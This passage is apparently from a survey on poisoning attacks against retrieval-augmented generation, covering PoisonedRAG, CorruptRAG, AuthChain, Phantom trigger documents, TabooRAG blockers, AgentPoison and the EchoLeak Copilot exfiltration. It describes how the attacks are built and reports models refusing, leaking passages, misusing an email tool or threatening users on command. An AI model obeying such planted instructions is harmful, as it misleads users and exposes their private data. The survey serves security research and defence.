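Zhong and colleagues showed that their passages could carry a fixed message by starting each one with a conspiracy slogan about chemtrails and tuning only the words after it. A single passage then reached the top 20 for 11.7% of queries, down from 84.2% without the slogan, and ten passages did so for 59.6%, down from 98.1%. Someone reading the search results would see the slogan, but it answers none of the questions. The drop shows that the two conditions compete for space, since words reserved for the message can't be used to match questions.

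Like Zou and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues distinguish their attack from training-data poisoning. The reason Zhong and colleagues give is that their attack does not change the retriever.

### A tiny share of the knowledge base, most of the context

Five planted texts added to a knowledge base of 2,681,468 make up about 0.0002% of it. In the Natural Questions test, an average of 4.8 of the five texts retrieved for each question were planted. Retrieval therefore raised the attacker's share to 96% of what the model read, an increase of about half a million times.

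The percentage of the knowledge base that is planted is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Karpukhin and colleagues had used. The planted share fell to about 0.00002%, but success on the Natural Questions targets fell only from 97% to 95%. This share is not comparable to the percentage of training data that is poisoned, because training has no retriever that discards nearly everything else just before the model answers.

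The share of the context that is planted matters much more. To measure its effect, the researchers controlled how many of the five texts given to the model were planted.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single false text among four clean ones worked about half the time, so the model does not simply follow the majority. He and colleagues had found that a mostly clean prompt gave more protection when the planted items were worked examples. One likely reason is that every clean example demonstrates the task, whereas a clean document may not contain the answer, so the planted text can be the only one of the five that answers the question.

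The success rate rose with the number of planted texts per question up to five, the number of documents the system retrieved (k), and then leveled off. Raising k above the number of planted texts lowered the success rate, because the additional documents were clean, but the decline was slow. With k at 50 and five planted texts per question, at most a tenth of the context was false, and the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA targets. Planting more texts raised the success rate again, and a system that reads 50 documents per question costs more to run.

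### Rerankers as an obstacle

The main PoisonedRAG experiments used one retriever, with no second check on its results. Many deployed systems add a reranker, which takes perhaps 100 candidates from the retriever and chooses the few that the model will read. A reranker processes the question and the passage together and compares their words directly, while a retriever only compares two vectors. This makes the reranker too slow to run on millions of passages, but better at detecting a passage with a question pasted onto the front.

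Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained a reranker on 1,000 examples that contained no attacks. It cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions from 72.6% to 34.8%. They also appended the target question to every candidate before reranking, so the planted texts lost the advantage of being the only ones that contained it. This change may account for part of the drop.

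Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found an even larger drop, from 88.2% to 13.3%, when they added both reranking and chunking, which cuts documents into passages. Chunking can separate the part of a planted document that matches the question from the part that makes the claim. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. These chunks hold about 20 words, far fewer than the 100-word passages common in earlier research, so this test was unusually hard on the attacker.

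Both groups then designed attacks for the whole pipeline. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) does the same, but plants only one document per question, made by editing a genuine, relevant passage. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Tested by | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Nie and colleagues | 88.2% | 13.3% (also chunked) |
| PoisonedRAG | Yang and colleagues | 72.6% | 34.8% |
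| Built for chunking and reranking | Nie and colleagues | 92.8% | 92.2% (also chunked) |
| Built for reranking | Yang and colleagues | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| One edited passage | Qian | 57.5% | 46.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models, rerankers and numbers of planted documents differ. But in both studies that also tested PoisonedRAG, the reranker weakened the new attack, which used coherent passages, far less than it weakened PoisonedRAG. Rerankers judge relevance more carefully than retrievers do, but they favor passages that answer the question clearly and stay on the subject, even if those passages are false. Yang and colleagues therefore extend the first of the two conditions to a "retrieval and reranking condition" and leave the second unchanged.

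Some of the new attacks assume an attacker who knows more than the one in black-box PoisonedRAG. Yang and colleagues reached 72.2% by using the reranker's weights to choose small spelling changes, about 1.3% of the text. Without access to the weights, their attack scored 63.0%. Qian raised the edited passage's success rate from 46.8% to 51.2% by tuning it against the same reranker the defender used.

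Combining keyword search with vector search may also make poisoning harder. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), a small study, tested an attack that needs two planted documents to be retrieved together. Its success rate fell from 38% with vector search alone to 0% with the combination, but attacks tuned for both kinds of search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. In Qian's tests, adding keyword search reduced success only from 57.5% to 52.3%. Adding it may help even less against black-box PoisonedRAG, whose texts begin with every keyword in the question.

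### Attacks with a single document

Planting five documents per question gives an attacker five chances to reach the context and can fill it completely. PoisonedRAG is much weaker with only one. Qian reran it on 361,000 passages with one document per question and measured 48.2% success. Zou and colleagues found nearly the same rate, 48%, with one planted text among five, although the models and scoring methods differed.

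Qian's attack shows why it is hard for one document to meet both conditions. After a false claim was added to a passage that had ranked first for the question, the passage stayed in the top ten only 38.2% of the time, because the new sentence changed the whole passage's vector. Rewording the passage beforehand to accommodate the claim raised that rate to 84.6%.

The attack's success rate still fell as the collection grew, from 59.8% with 100,000 passages to 41.5% with 21 million, a much steeper decline than PoisonedRAG's with five texts. Qian's success rates may be somewhat too high. The reworded passage scored 21.3% before it contained the false claim, which suggests that the language model judge counted some answers that the attack had not caused.

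Yang and colleagues reached 58.6% on Natural Questions with one document and a reranker, but only 31.6% on MS-MARCO. The highest figures come from *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its planted document describes the true answer as formerly correct and cites made-up events and expert bodies that have supposedly overturned it. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions targets across four small language models, compared with 30% to 46% for PoisonedRAG limited to one document. It also beat the best earlier single-document attack, usually AuthChain, by 5 to 9 percentage points.

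However, the knowledge base in that test was tiny. Lu and colleagues planted 100 documents, one per question, among only 115 to 127 clean passages, so planted documents made up about 45% of the collection. In PoisonedRAG, the texts planted for one question made up 0.0002%. Every attack Lu and colleagues tried got at least one planted document into the top five for every question. On MS-MARCO, where they used 9,139 clean passages, ToxicRAG got one into the top five for 66% of questions and succeeded on 61% to 63%.

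The Natural Questions figures are therefore a poor measure of retrievability, but they can be used to compare persuasiveness. A planted document ranked first for 90% of the questions under PoisonedRAG and only 47% under ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded two to three times as often. Because retrieval was almost guaranteed, most of that difference probably came from how the false claim was written.

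## When models believe a document over their own knowledge

How likely a model is to repeat a planted document's claim depends on the document's wording and on what the model learned in training. Researchers have measured which answer a model gives when it learned the right one but its context contains a wrong one.

### Correct documents with altered answers

To test this, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used 1,294 questions written from drug reference pages, news reports, Olympic records and Wikipedia articles. The researchers first asked each model the question alone to get its prior answer, then supplied the source page with the correct answer changed by a set amount. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names to three degrees, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene (slight) or Blob Lawnface (comical).

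The first two columns of figures cover cases where the model's prior answer was right and the document was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Switched to the wrong document | Switched to a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |
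| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

The first two columns don't add up to 100% because models sometimes gave a third answer. These models are all old now. GPT-4o topped a popular chatbot ranking at the time but was second worst at resisting false documents, so general ability did not guarantee resistance.

Models followed a document less often the further its answer was from the truth. In one example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, while the reference page gave 30 mg. It changed its answer to 30 mg after reading the correct page, but it also changed it to 45 mg, a moderate overdose, after reading a page altered to give that dose. It kept its answer of 20 mg when the altered page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

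The model's confidence in its prior answer also mattered, though the effect was modest. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words of that answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

### Measurements on current models

Newer models still follow false documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on health, psychology and economics questions that all five reliably answered correctly on their own. For each question, a language model wrote a document arguing for the most plausible wrong option. In multiple-choice tests, the models chose the document's answer more often than not, and only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. GPT-5.4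 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. The models mostly resisted the more blatant falsehoods in FaithEval, an older test.

Reasoning before answering did not solve the problem. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user. In a second experiment with realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. *The Facade of Truth* (January 2026) reports a similar result. It tested seven models, including GPT-5 and a reasoning model, on spotting misinformation, and found that carefully refined fake evidence cut their accuracy by 43.8% to 82.5% in relative terms.

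Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured even higher rates with a much simpler method, putting one false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Some of the 450 questions were obscure, so the models may not have known the answers. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that setup, the models also gave the false answer less often for well-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick gave it for 84.6% of the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers and 53.8% of those with the most.

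These figures may measure obedience more than belief. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they followed it almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the same false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. So some models could still produce the right answer but had taken the prompt as a request for the document's answer. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models, some with built-in reasoning, followed the document 95% to 99% of the time, but that condition served only as a baseline and likewise doesn't measure how easily they are misled in general. The distinction gives RAG operators little reassurance, because a typical RAG prompt tells the model to use the retrieved text.

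### What sways a model when documents disagree

A RAG system usually retrieves several documents, which may contradict one another as well as the model. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web paragraphs on each side. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those texts, and counted how often its answer matched each paragraph.

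They then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect on a paragraph's success rate or slightly lowered it, while adding a line at the top that named the question raised it substantially. Relevance therefore helps a text persuade a model as well as get retrieved, which supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that the question pasted at the start of their planted texts had both effects. The models were Llama 2, GPT-4 and others of that period, and in GPT-4 success did not correlate with similarity to the question.

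Later studies partly reverse the finding that style and sources hardly matter. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) phrased the same false facts in 19 ways and tested them on 18 open models. Citing an authority, writing formally and phrasing the claim as a command ("Remember that...") persuaded models more than average. Hedged claims and reports of what someone else believes persuaded them less. Larger models followed the false statements less than smaller ones did, and instruction-tuned models followed them less than models without that tuning.

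In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated the effect of a claim's source by giving 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people and places, of which the models had no prior knowledge. All 13 favored a claim with a named source over one without, and 11 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users.

The later studies may disagree with Wan and colleagues because they used different materials. Wan and colleagues edited web paragraphs that averaged 365 words and differed in many other ways, while the later studies used single sentences or matched tables, where a small preference could show. A formal style doesn't always help an attacker. Luo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 became less willing to carry out a task as the false document behind it became more formal and detailed.

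In Schuster and colleagues' tests, showing one social media user's table twice was enough to make all 13 models prefer it to a government table. Naming two users above a single copy was not enough, so the models were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. Telling the models to ignore repetition usually failed to restore the original ranking, although fine-tuning one small model removed up to 79% of the effect. Repetition probably helps PoisonedRAG, which plants five similar texts for each question.

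How much a text appeals to a model also depends on the other texts it competes with. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, trained a small model to rewrite search snippets so that an AI-written overview would cite them. The training failed until the rewriter could see the competing snippets. An attacker who plants a document in advance normally can't see the competing documents, but can guess that most of them will give the right answer.

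### CorruptRAG and the false correction

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that needs one planted document per question. It assumes the attacker knows the correct answer but cannot see the knowledge base or the inner workings of the retriever and model. The planted text opens with the question, as in PoisonedRAG. It then labels the correct answer as outdated, warns that many texts still repeat it, and gives the false answer as the one that the latest data support.

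Clean documents in the top-k would normally weaken the attack, but the planted text includes a warning that such documents will appear. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as a fluent passage of about 30 words, intended to affect answers to related questions too.

The two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of targets across three question sets and four models, all from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. Success hardly changed when the system retrieved 30 documents instead of 5. Zhang and colleagues also tried a defense that adds more correct texts to the context. On Natural Questions, it reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG with one document from 69% to 14%, but reduced the success rate of CorruptRAG's first version only from 97% to 80%. Adding correct texts works much less well when the planted document already discredits them.

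### AuthChain and borrowed authority

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that also plants one document but does not paste the question into it. A language model first extracts what the question asks for, which people or things it mentions, and how they are related. It then drafts a passage that gives the false answer, and a second model checks the draft and returns it for revision if any of these elements is missing. This makes the passage easy to retrieve and more complete than genuine documents that each cover only part of the question. The last step adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution.

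The table shows success rates against GPT-4o with one planted document per question and five documents retrieved. Both groups used the same retriever, but their results for PoisonedRAG differ, so each new attack is best compared with the baseline from its own study.

| Attack | Tested by | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Zhang and colleagues | 52% | 67% | 61% |
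| Instruction to give the false answer | Zhang and colleagues | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | Zhang and colleagues | 89% | 84% | 85% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | Zhang and colleagues | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| PoisonedRAG | Chang and colleagues | 44% | 54% | 25% |
| AuthChain | Chang and colleagues | 81% | 88% | 84% |

To test authority more directly, Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents. They replaced the answers in genuine documents with false ones, then made a second copy of each altered document with signs of authority added. When three-quarters of the documents in the knowledge base were correct, the plain false documents changed GPT-4o's answer 2.5% of the time, and the versions with signs of authority changed it 46.1% of the time. Not all of this difference is due to authority, because the added text also included recent dates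 and was written to match the question, and Wan and colleagues had found that relevance alone is persuasive.

Authority and completeness are just as useful to honest writers. Chang and colleagues rewrote correct documents to cover every element of the question, then presented them alongside false ones. With equal numbers of correct and false documents, average accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1%.

### The cost of resisting

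A genuine update often has the same form as a CorruptRAG text. When a company replaces its chief executive, an accurate page will explain that older articles name the previous one. The model cannot distinguish the two by their wording, and operators use RAG so that newer documents can override what the model learned in training. Typical evasion attacks make a classifier misclassify its input, whereas a model that follows a planted document is doing what its operator wants it to do with documents in general.

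ClashEval provides the clearest measurement of how making a model resist wrong documents also makes it reject correct ones. Wu and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the nearly always high confidence of answers given with a document, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. For GPT-4o, wrong answers copied from documents fell from 30.4% of all conflicts to 10.7%, while wrong answers that the model kept despite a correct document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%.

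However, the document was wrong in half of those conflicts, far more than most systems would encounter. If the error rates stayed the same, the correction would do more harm than good when fewer than about a quarter of conflicts involved a wrong document. An operator who rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer the trusting model, even though it would be nearly defenseless on the few questions an attacker targeted.

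Retrieving more documents involves a similar trade-off. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each prompt, GPT-4o copied the false answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%, and its use of correct documents fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. The trade-off was worse for Claude Opus, which copied false answers 23.7% of the time, down from 28.7%, but used correct documents 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%.

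Relying on a model's stronger memory of well-known subjects also has a drawback, because well-known facts change, such as who holds the political offices that Lewis and colleagues used to show that a knowledge base could be updated. Jeripity Venkata tested only false statements, mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film, so the results don't show whether models would resist a true report of an election just as strongly. Models can rely too heavily on memory. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), they did little better than chance when they had to reason from a premise that contradicted what they knew, and fine-tuning barely helped. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that always following the context and always trusting memory can both do harm.

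Chang and colleagues also tested AstuteRAG, which checks retrieved text against the model's own knowledge. It reduced AuthChain's average success rate from 78–87% to 29–41%, depending on the question set. The questions mostly had stable answers that the models could have learned in training, so the test could not measure how many true updates AstuteRAG would reject.

The model can also report the conflict and let the user decide. In Luo and colleagues' writing tasks, GPT-5.4 usually completed the task but corrected the false claim more often than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for the model's own answer separately from the document's, but the model has already seen the document, which may influence its own answer. Reporting depends on the model noticing a conflict, and Luo and colleagues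 found that models usually failed to flag the plausible errors that a user is least likely to catch.

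## Documents that wait for a trigger or block answers

Each planted document described so far gives a chosen false answer to a chosen question, so it is the retrieval version of targeted training-data poisoning. In 2024, researchers also built retrieval versions of backdoors and availability attacks without changing any model's weights.

### Phantom and the trigger word

In the backdoor version, the retriever returns the planted document only when a question contains a certain word. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) uses words that people type anyway, such as "iphone", "netflix" and "lebron james". The attacker plants one document, for instance by emailing it to someone whose RAG system searches the files on their computer, and doesn't need to know the rest of the question. In the main experiments, the attacker also has the weights of the retriever and the language model.

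The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker takes a set of ordinary questions, adds the trigger t to a copy of each, and searches for a passage p that minimizes this quantity:

L = (1/n) Σ [sim(p, q_j) − sim(p, q_j + t)]

Here sim is the retriever's score and q_j is one of the n questions. A passage that scores 0.3 for a question and 0.9 for the same question with the trigger added contributes −0.6. The search uses HotFlip, the word-substitution method from white-box PoisonedRAG. The search is necessary because a passage that only repeated the trigger never reached the top-k.

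The passage also contains a command, such as an instruction not to answer the question. Some models do not follow certain commands, so in the second stage the attacker uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to follow the command. The model does not have to recognize the trigger, because the retriever keeps the passage out of the context for questions without it.

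The table gives the range over three triggers for each objective, with 25 real questions per trigger.

| Model | Refused, no attack | Refused, attack | Biased opinion, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51–52% | 87–93% | 80–91% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13–33% | 88–100% | 81–89% |
| Gemma-7B | 49–57% | 67–85% | 83–84% |
| Llama3-8B | 7–19% | 75–93% | 85–96% |

Both Gemma models refused about half the questions even without the attack, so their refusal rates under attack overstate its effect. No model gave the biased opinions without the attack. Vicuna-7B and Gemma-7B needed the second stage for the biased-opinion objective, and it raised the attack's success rates on them by about 38 percentage points.

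Chaudhari and colleagues also tried to make models reveal the retrieved passages, email them to the attacker, or abuse the user. Llama3-8B used its email tool as commanded 64.0% of the time. Vicuna-7B insulted the user 52.0% of the time and Llama3-8B made death threats 28.0% of the time, but neither did so without the second stage. The refusal attack also worked on larger models whose weights the attacker did not have, succeeding 50.7% to 68.0% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.7% to 25.3% on GPT-4. The researchers also made NVIDIA's ChatRTX give biased opinions and leak passages, without knowing which retriever it used.

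A later benchmark, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), could not reproduce Phantom's results. It measured 0% success on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. Gemini reached 43%, but none of the other nine models tested, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, went above 19%. However, Phantom's retrieval score was 0.00, so the planted text hardly ever reached the models, and Gemini's refusals probably had another cause. Retrieval may have failed partly because the benchmark ranked documents by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length; attacks generally did better against the dot product. The test suggests that trigger documents are hard to get retrieved, but it can't show whether newer models would obey them.

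### Blocker documents

In an availability attack, the attacker wants the system to decline a question. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. Unlike a false answer, a refusal contains nothing to fact-check, and users are accustomed to refusals.

The attacker can add one document, edit it repeatedly, and put questions to the system, but doesn't know which retriever or model it uses. The attacker does know the exact wording of the target question. As in PoisonedRAG, the document begins with that question. The researchers tried three ways of writing the rest:

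- an instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse
- a passage by GPT-4 Turbo, usually saying that the answer is unclear
- 50 tokens found by trial and error

In each round of the trial-and-error version, the attacker tries 32 replacements for one token, asks the system the question with each, and keeps the one that brings the response closest to a refusal. This took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions, which an operator might well notice.

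More than 97% of these documents reached the top five for their target question, and none did for any other target question. Excluding questions the system had already failed to answer, success ranged from 28–45% on Mistral-7B to 58–72% on Llama-2-7B, depending on the questions, the retriever and the kind of refusal. One document could therefore often override four clean ones. On Natural Questions, the instruction did better when it told the model to say it didn't know (71% to 90%), but it depends on the model following commands in documents. GPT-4 Turbo's passages succeeded at most 53% of the time.

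When the researchers reworded the question, the retriever still usually found the trial-and-error blockers, but their success rate fell to 16% or less. Blockers made for small models worked at most 13% of the time on larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Shafran and colleagues also noticed that Llama-2-7B, the model they found easiest to block, had the best overall score on a well-known trustworthiness test. A model trained to avoid harmful answers may be quicker to refuse. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison covered only three models and other safety tests did not show the same pattern. A later attack provided stronger evidence because it exploited safety training directly.

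### Blocking newer models

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TabooRAG, an attack that plants one fluent document describing the subject of the question as dangerous or legally restricted. The document might cite an invented court order that forbids naming the person the question asks about. It contains no instruction to refuse, but the model declines to answer because of its safety training.

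The attacker writes the document with the help of a freely available model and never queries the target system. This works because different companies train their models to refuse similar things. Documents tested only on Llama-3-8B blocked GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions.

The next table compares attacks on GPT-5.2. Figures in brackets are success rates when a prompt-injection filter checked new documents before the system indexed them.

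| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error blocker | 21.5% (5.0%) | 25.2% (6.5%) | 19.5% (4.6%) |
| Safety warning with an instruction | 25.0% (0.0%) | 87.7% (0.0%) | 8.5% (1.3%) |
| PoisonedRAG, with a refusal as its answer | 42.8% (28.7%) | 43.1% (15.4%) | 29.4% (17.6%) |
| AuthChain, with a refusal as its answer | 26.1% (21.5%) | 58.5% (55.4%) | 36.1% (34.8%) |
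| TabooRAG | 76.3% (73.1%) | 94.5% (76.0%) | 68.5% (67.8%) |

The first two attacks failed for different reasons. Trial-and-error blockers reached the top five at least 89% of the time, but they mostly had no effect on GPT-5.2. The safety warning usually worked when it reached the top five, but it did so for only 36% of the Natural Questions targets and 16% of the MS-MARCO targets.

Newer models therefore do not reliably ignore commands in retrieved text. *DenialRAG* (2026) also found this for attacks meant to produce false answers. With one planted document, a direct instruction succeeded on 91% to 99% of targets with GPT-5.2, more than any subtler attack. On GPT-5.5, the most successful attack was the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, which presents its false answer as an update.

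An attacker can also make the system give a useless answer instead of refusing. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the origin of the song "Hotel California". The attacked system discusses the song at length but commits to no answer, citing conflicts between sources that the attacker made up. Their attack got such answers more than 79% of the time, mostly on old open models, while outright refusals stayed below 15%. An operator who counts refusals would miss this attack, and users would probably blame gaps in the knowledge base.

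Blockers seem to work best when the knowledge base has few passages on a subject. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added more correct passages on each target question from Natural Questions, the success rate of Shafran's three kinds of blocker fell from 59–87% to 1–5%. The correct passages had taken most of the top retrieval results. Someone trying to hide an old news story about a little-known person would have to outrank far fewer correct passages.

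### Planted examples in an agent's memory

Many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, store solved tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted harmful examples in such stores. In one test, they added 20 examples to a driving agent's roughly 23,000 stored experiences to make it stop suddenly.

The attacker searches for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the retriever's vector space, then plants examples containing that phrase. The planted examples are the only ones nearby, so the retriever returns them. Across driving, question-answering and health-record agents, the retriever returned only planted examples for 81.2% of requests with the trigger. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by 0.74% on average.

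The intended harm occurred in 62.6% of tests, but this figure probably includes failures that the attack did not cause. A rival attack on the health-record agent scored 45.8% on the same measure, even though it filled the retrieved examples only 9.4% of the time.

The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Zhang, Xin and colleagues adapted the attack to cause refusals in ordinary RAG, and it succeeded on 79% to 100% of Natural Questions targets across the ten newer models they tested. Unlike Phantom, the attack needs a phrase that nobody would type by chance, so someone has to add it to the request.

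### How closely the pairs match

The table sets each kind of training-data poisoning above its retrieval version.

| Attack | Attacker must control | What sets it off | Reach | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training-data poisoning | Some training data | The chosen input | That input | Until clean retraining |
| Knowledge corruption | One or a few documents | Anyone asking the chosen question | That question and close variants | While the documents reach the top-k |
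| Training backdoor | Some training data, and usually the later input | A trigger, usually added by the attacker | Every input with the trigger | Until clean retraining |
| Trigger document | One document | A word users type anyway | Every question with that word | While the document reaches the top-k |
| Availability poisoning | Some training data | Any input | The whole model | Until clean retraining |
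| Blocker document | One document | Anyone asking the chosen question | That question, sometimes only in one wording | While the document reaches the top-k |

The attack in *Phantom* closely resembles a training backdoor. *Phantom* describes it as mimicking one, and *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, classifies both as backdoors, one planted at test time and the other in training. They differ mainly in who supplies the trigger. An attacker using the backdoored sign detector of Gu and colleagues has to put a sticker on a stop sign. Phantom's attacker can wait for strangers to supply the trigger, but can't choose when the attack happens or to whom.

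Who types the trigger matters most when the aim is to steal documents. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes an attacker who trains a backdoor into a language model, waits for a company to connect it to private files, and then types the trigger to make the model reveal them. With Phantom, an innocent user types the trigger, and the private passages appear on that user's screen. The attacker gets them only if the system can also send them out, for instance by email.

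The match between availability attacks and blocker documents is much looser. Nelson and co-workers' attack on a spam filter affected legitimate mail in general, whereas a blocker stops one question. Its reach is closer to that of knowledge corruption with "I don't know" as the chosen answer, and a check of the system's overall accuracy would not reveal it. Shafran and colleagues left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions. Phantom's refusal version does this for questions that share a word, if the retriever returns the document.

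Few defense studies address attacks with open-ended targets, such as all future questions about a subject. Xu and colleagues count only 2 out of 56, compared with 31 out of 64 attack studies.

An attack can persist in an agent's memory even after the document that started it is deleted. In the benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026), the attacker reaches the memory only indirectly. The agent reads poisoned text during one task, its own software saves part of that session, and the agent retrieves that part in later tasks.

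In all three pairs, the retrieval version leaves evidence a person can read. A trigger document is stored as text in the knowledge base, with its command in plain words, whereas nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. The operator still has to find the document among perhaps millions of others. Phantom's jumbled tokens would look odd to anyone who opened the file, but a TabooRAG document is written to pass for an encyclopedia entry or a legal notice.

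## How official taxonomies classify indirect prompt injection

Security agencies and standards groups publish lists of known attacks on AI systems, which companies use to decide what to defend against. The lists classify documents planted for an AI system to retrieve differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts them under indirect prompt injection. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) classifies much the same attacks as evasion, and MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, has an entry called RAG Poisoning.

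Classifying three documents makes the differences easier to see. The first is the made-up notice that Harwick library closes at nine on Fridays, which is false but gives the model no instructions. The second is a trigger document like Phantom's, which carries a command and reaches the model only when a question contains a certain word. The third is an email with a hidden instruction and no trigger, for which there is a real case.

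### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found it and made it public in June 2025. They showed that an outsider could steal company data by sending an employee one email.

The email contained instructions meant for Copilot and did nothing until the employee asked about a subject the email covered. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the instructions and put confidential details from its context into the web address of an image. When the employee's software loaded the image, it sent those details to the attacker. The employee never had to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft ran a filter meant to catch injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording the email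 as if for a human reader.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers were affected, so EchoLeak was a demonstration on a real product rather than a known theft. Like any planted document, the email could work only if Copilot retrieved it and then acted on it.

### NIST and the attacker's capabilities

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues limit poisoning to the training stage and use "evasion" only for predictive AI, such as classifiers. Their index of attacks on generative AI lists prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, but not evasion.

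Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by what the attacker can change. "Training data control" means inserting or modifying training examples, and "resource control" means modifying documents or web pages that a model will read at runtime. One act can involve both. For example, they describe attackers who buy web domains that a training dataset links to and replace the pages. If a search engine also indexes those pages, the same purchase poisons one model's training data and plants documents for another model to retrieve.

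The taxonomy lists "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique of indirect prompt injection, with PoisonedRAG and Phantom as examples. This grouping fits the capabilities the attacks require, since both need resource control, but it explains less well why they work. EchoLeak and Phantom's commands work because the model lacks separate channels for data and instructions. But the library notice would mislead even a model that kept the two perfectly separate, since a statement about closing times is data.

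In the 2023 edition, published in January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues already separated poisoning from indirect prompt injection and placed poisoning under supply-chain attacks. That edition predates PoisonedRAG and Phantom, so the 2025 edition fitted both into the existing structure. Vassilev and colleagues also warned in the introduction to the 2023 edition that connecting language models to company documents could expose confidential data to attack, the risk EchoLeak later demonstrated.

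### BSI's broad use of "evasion"

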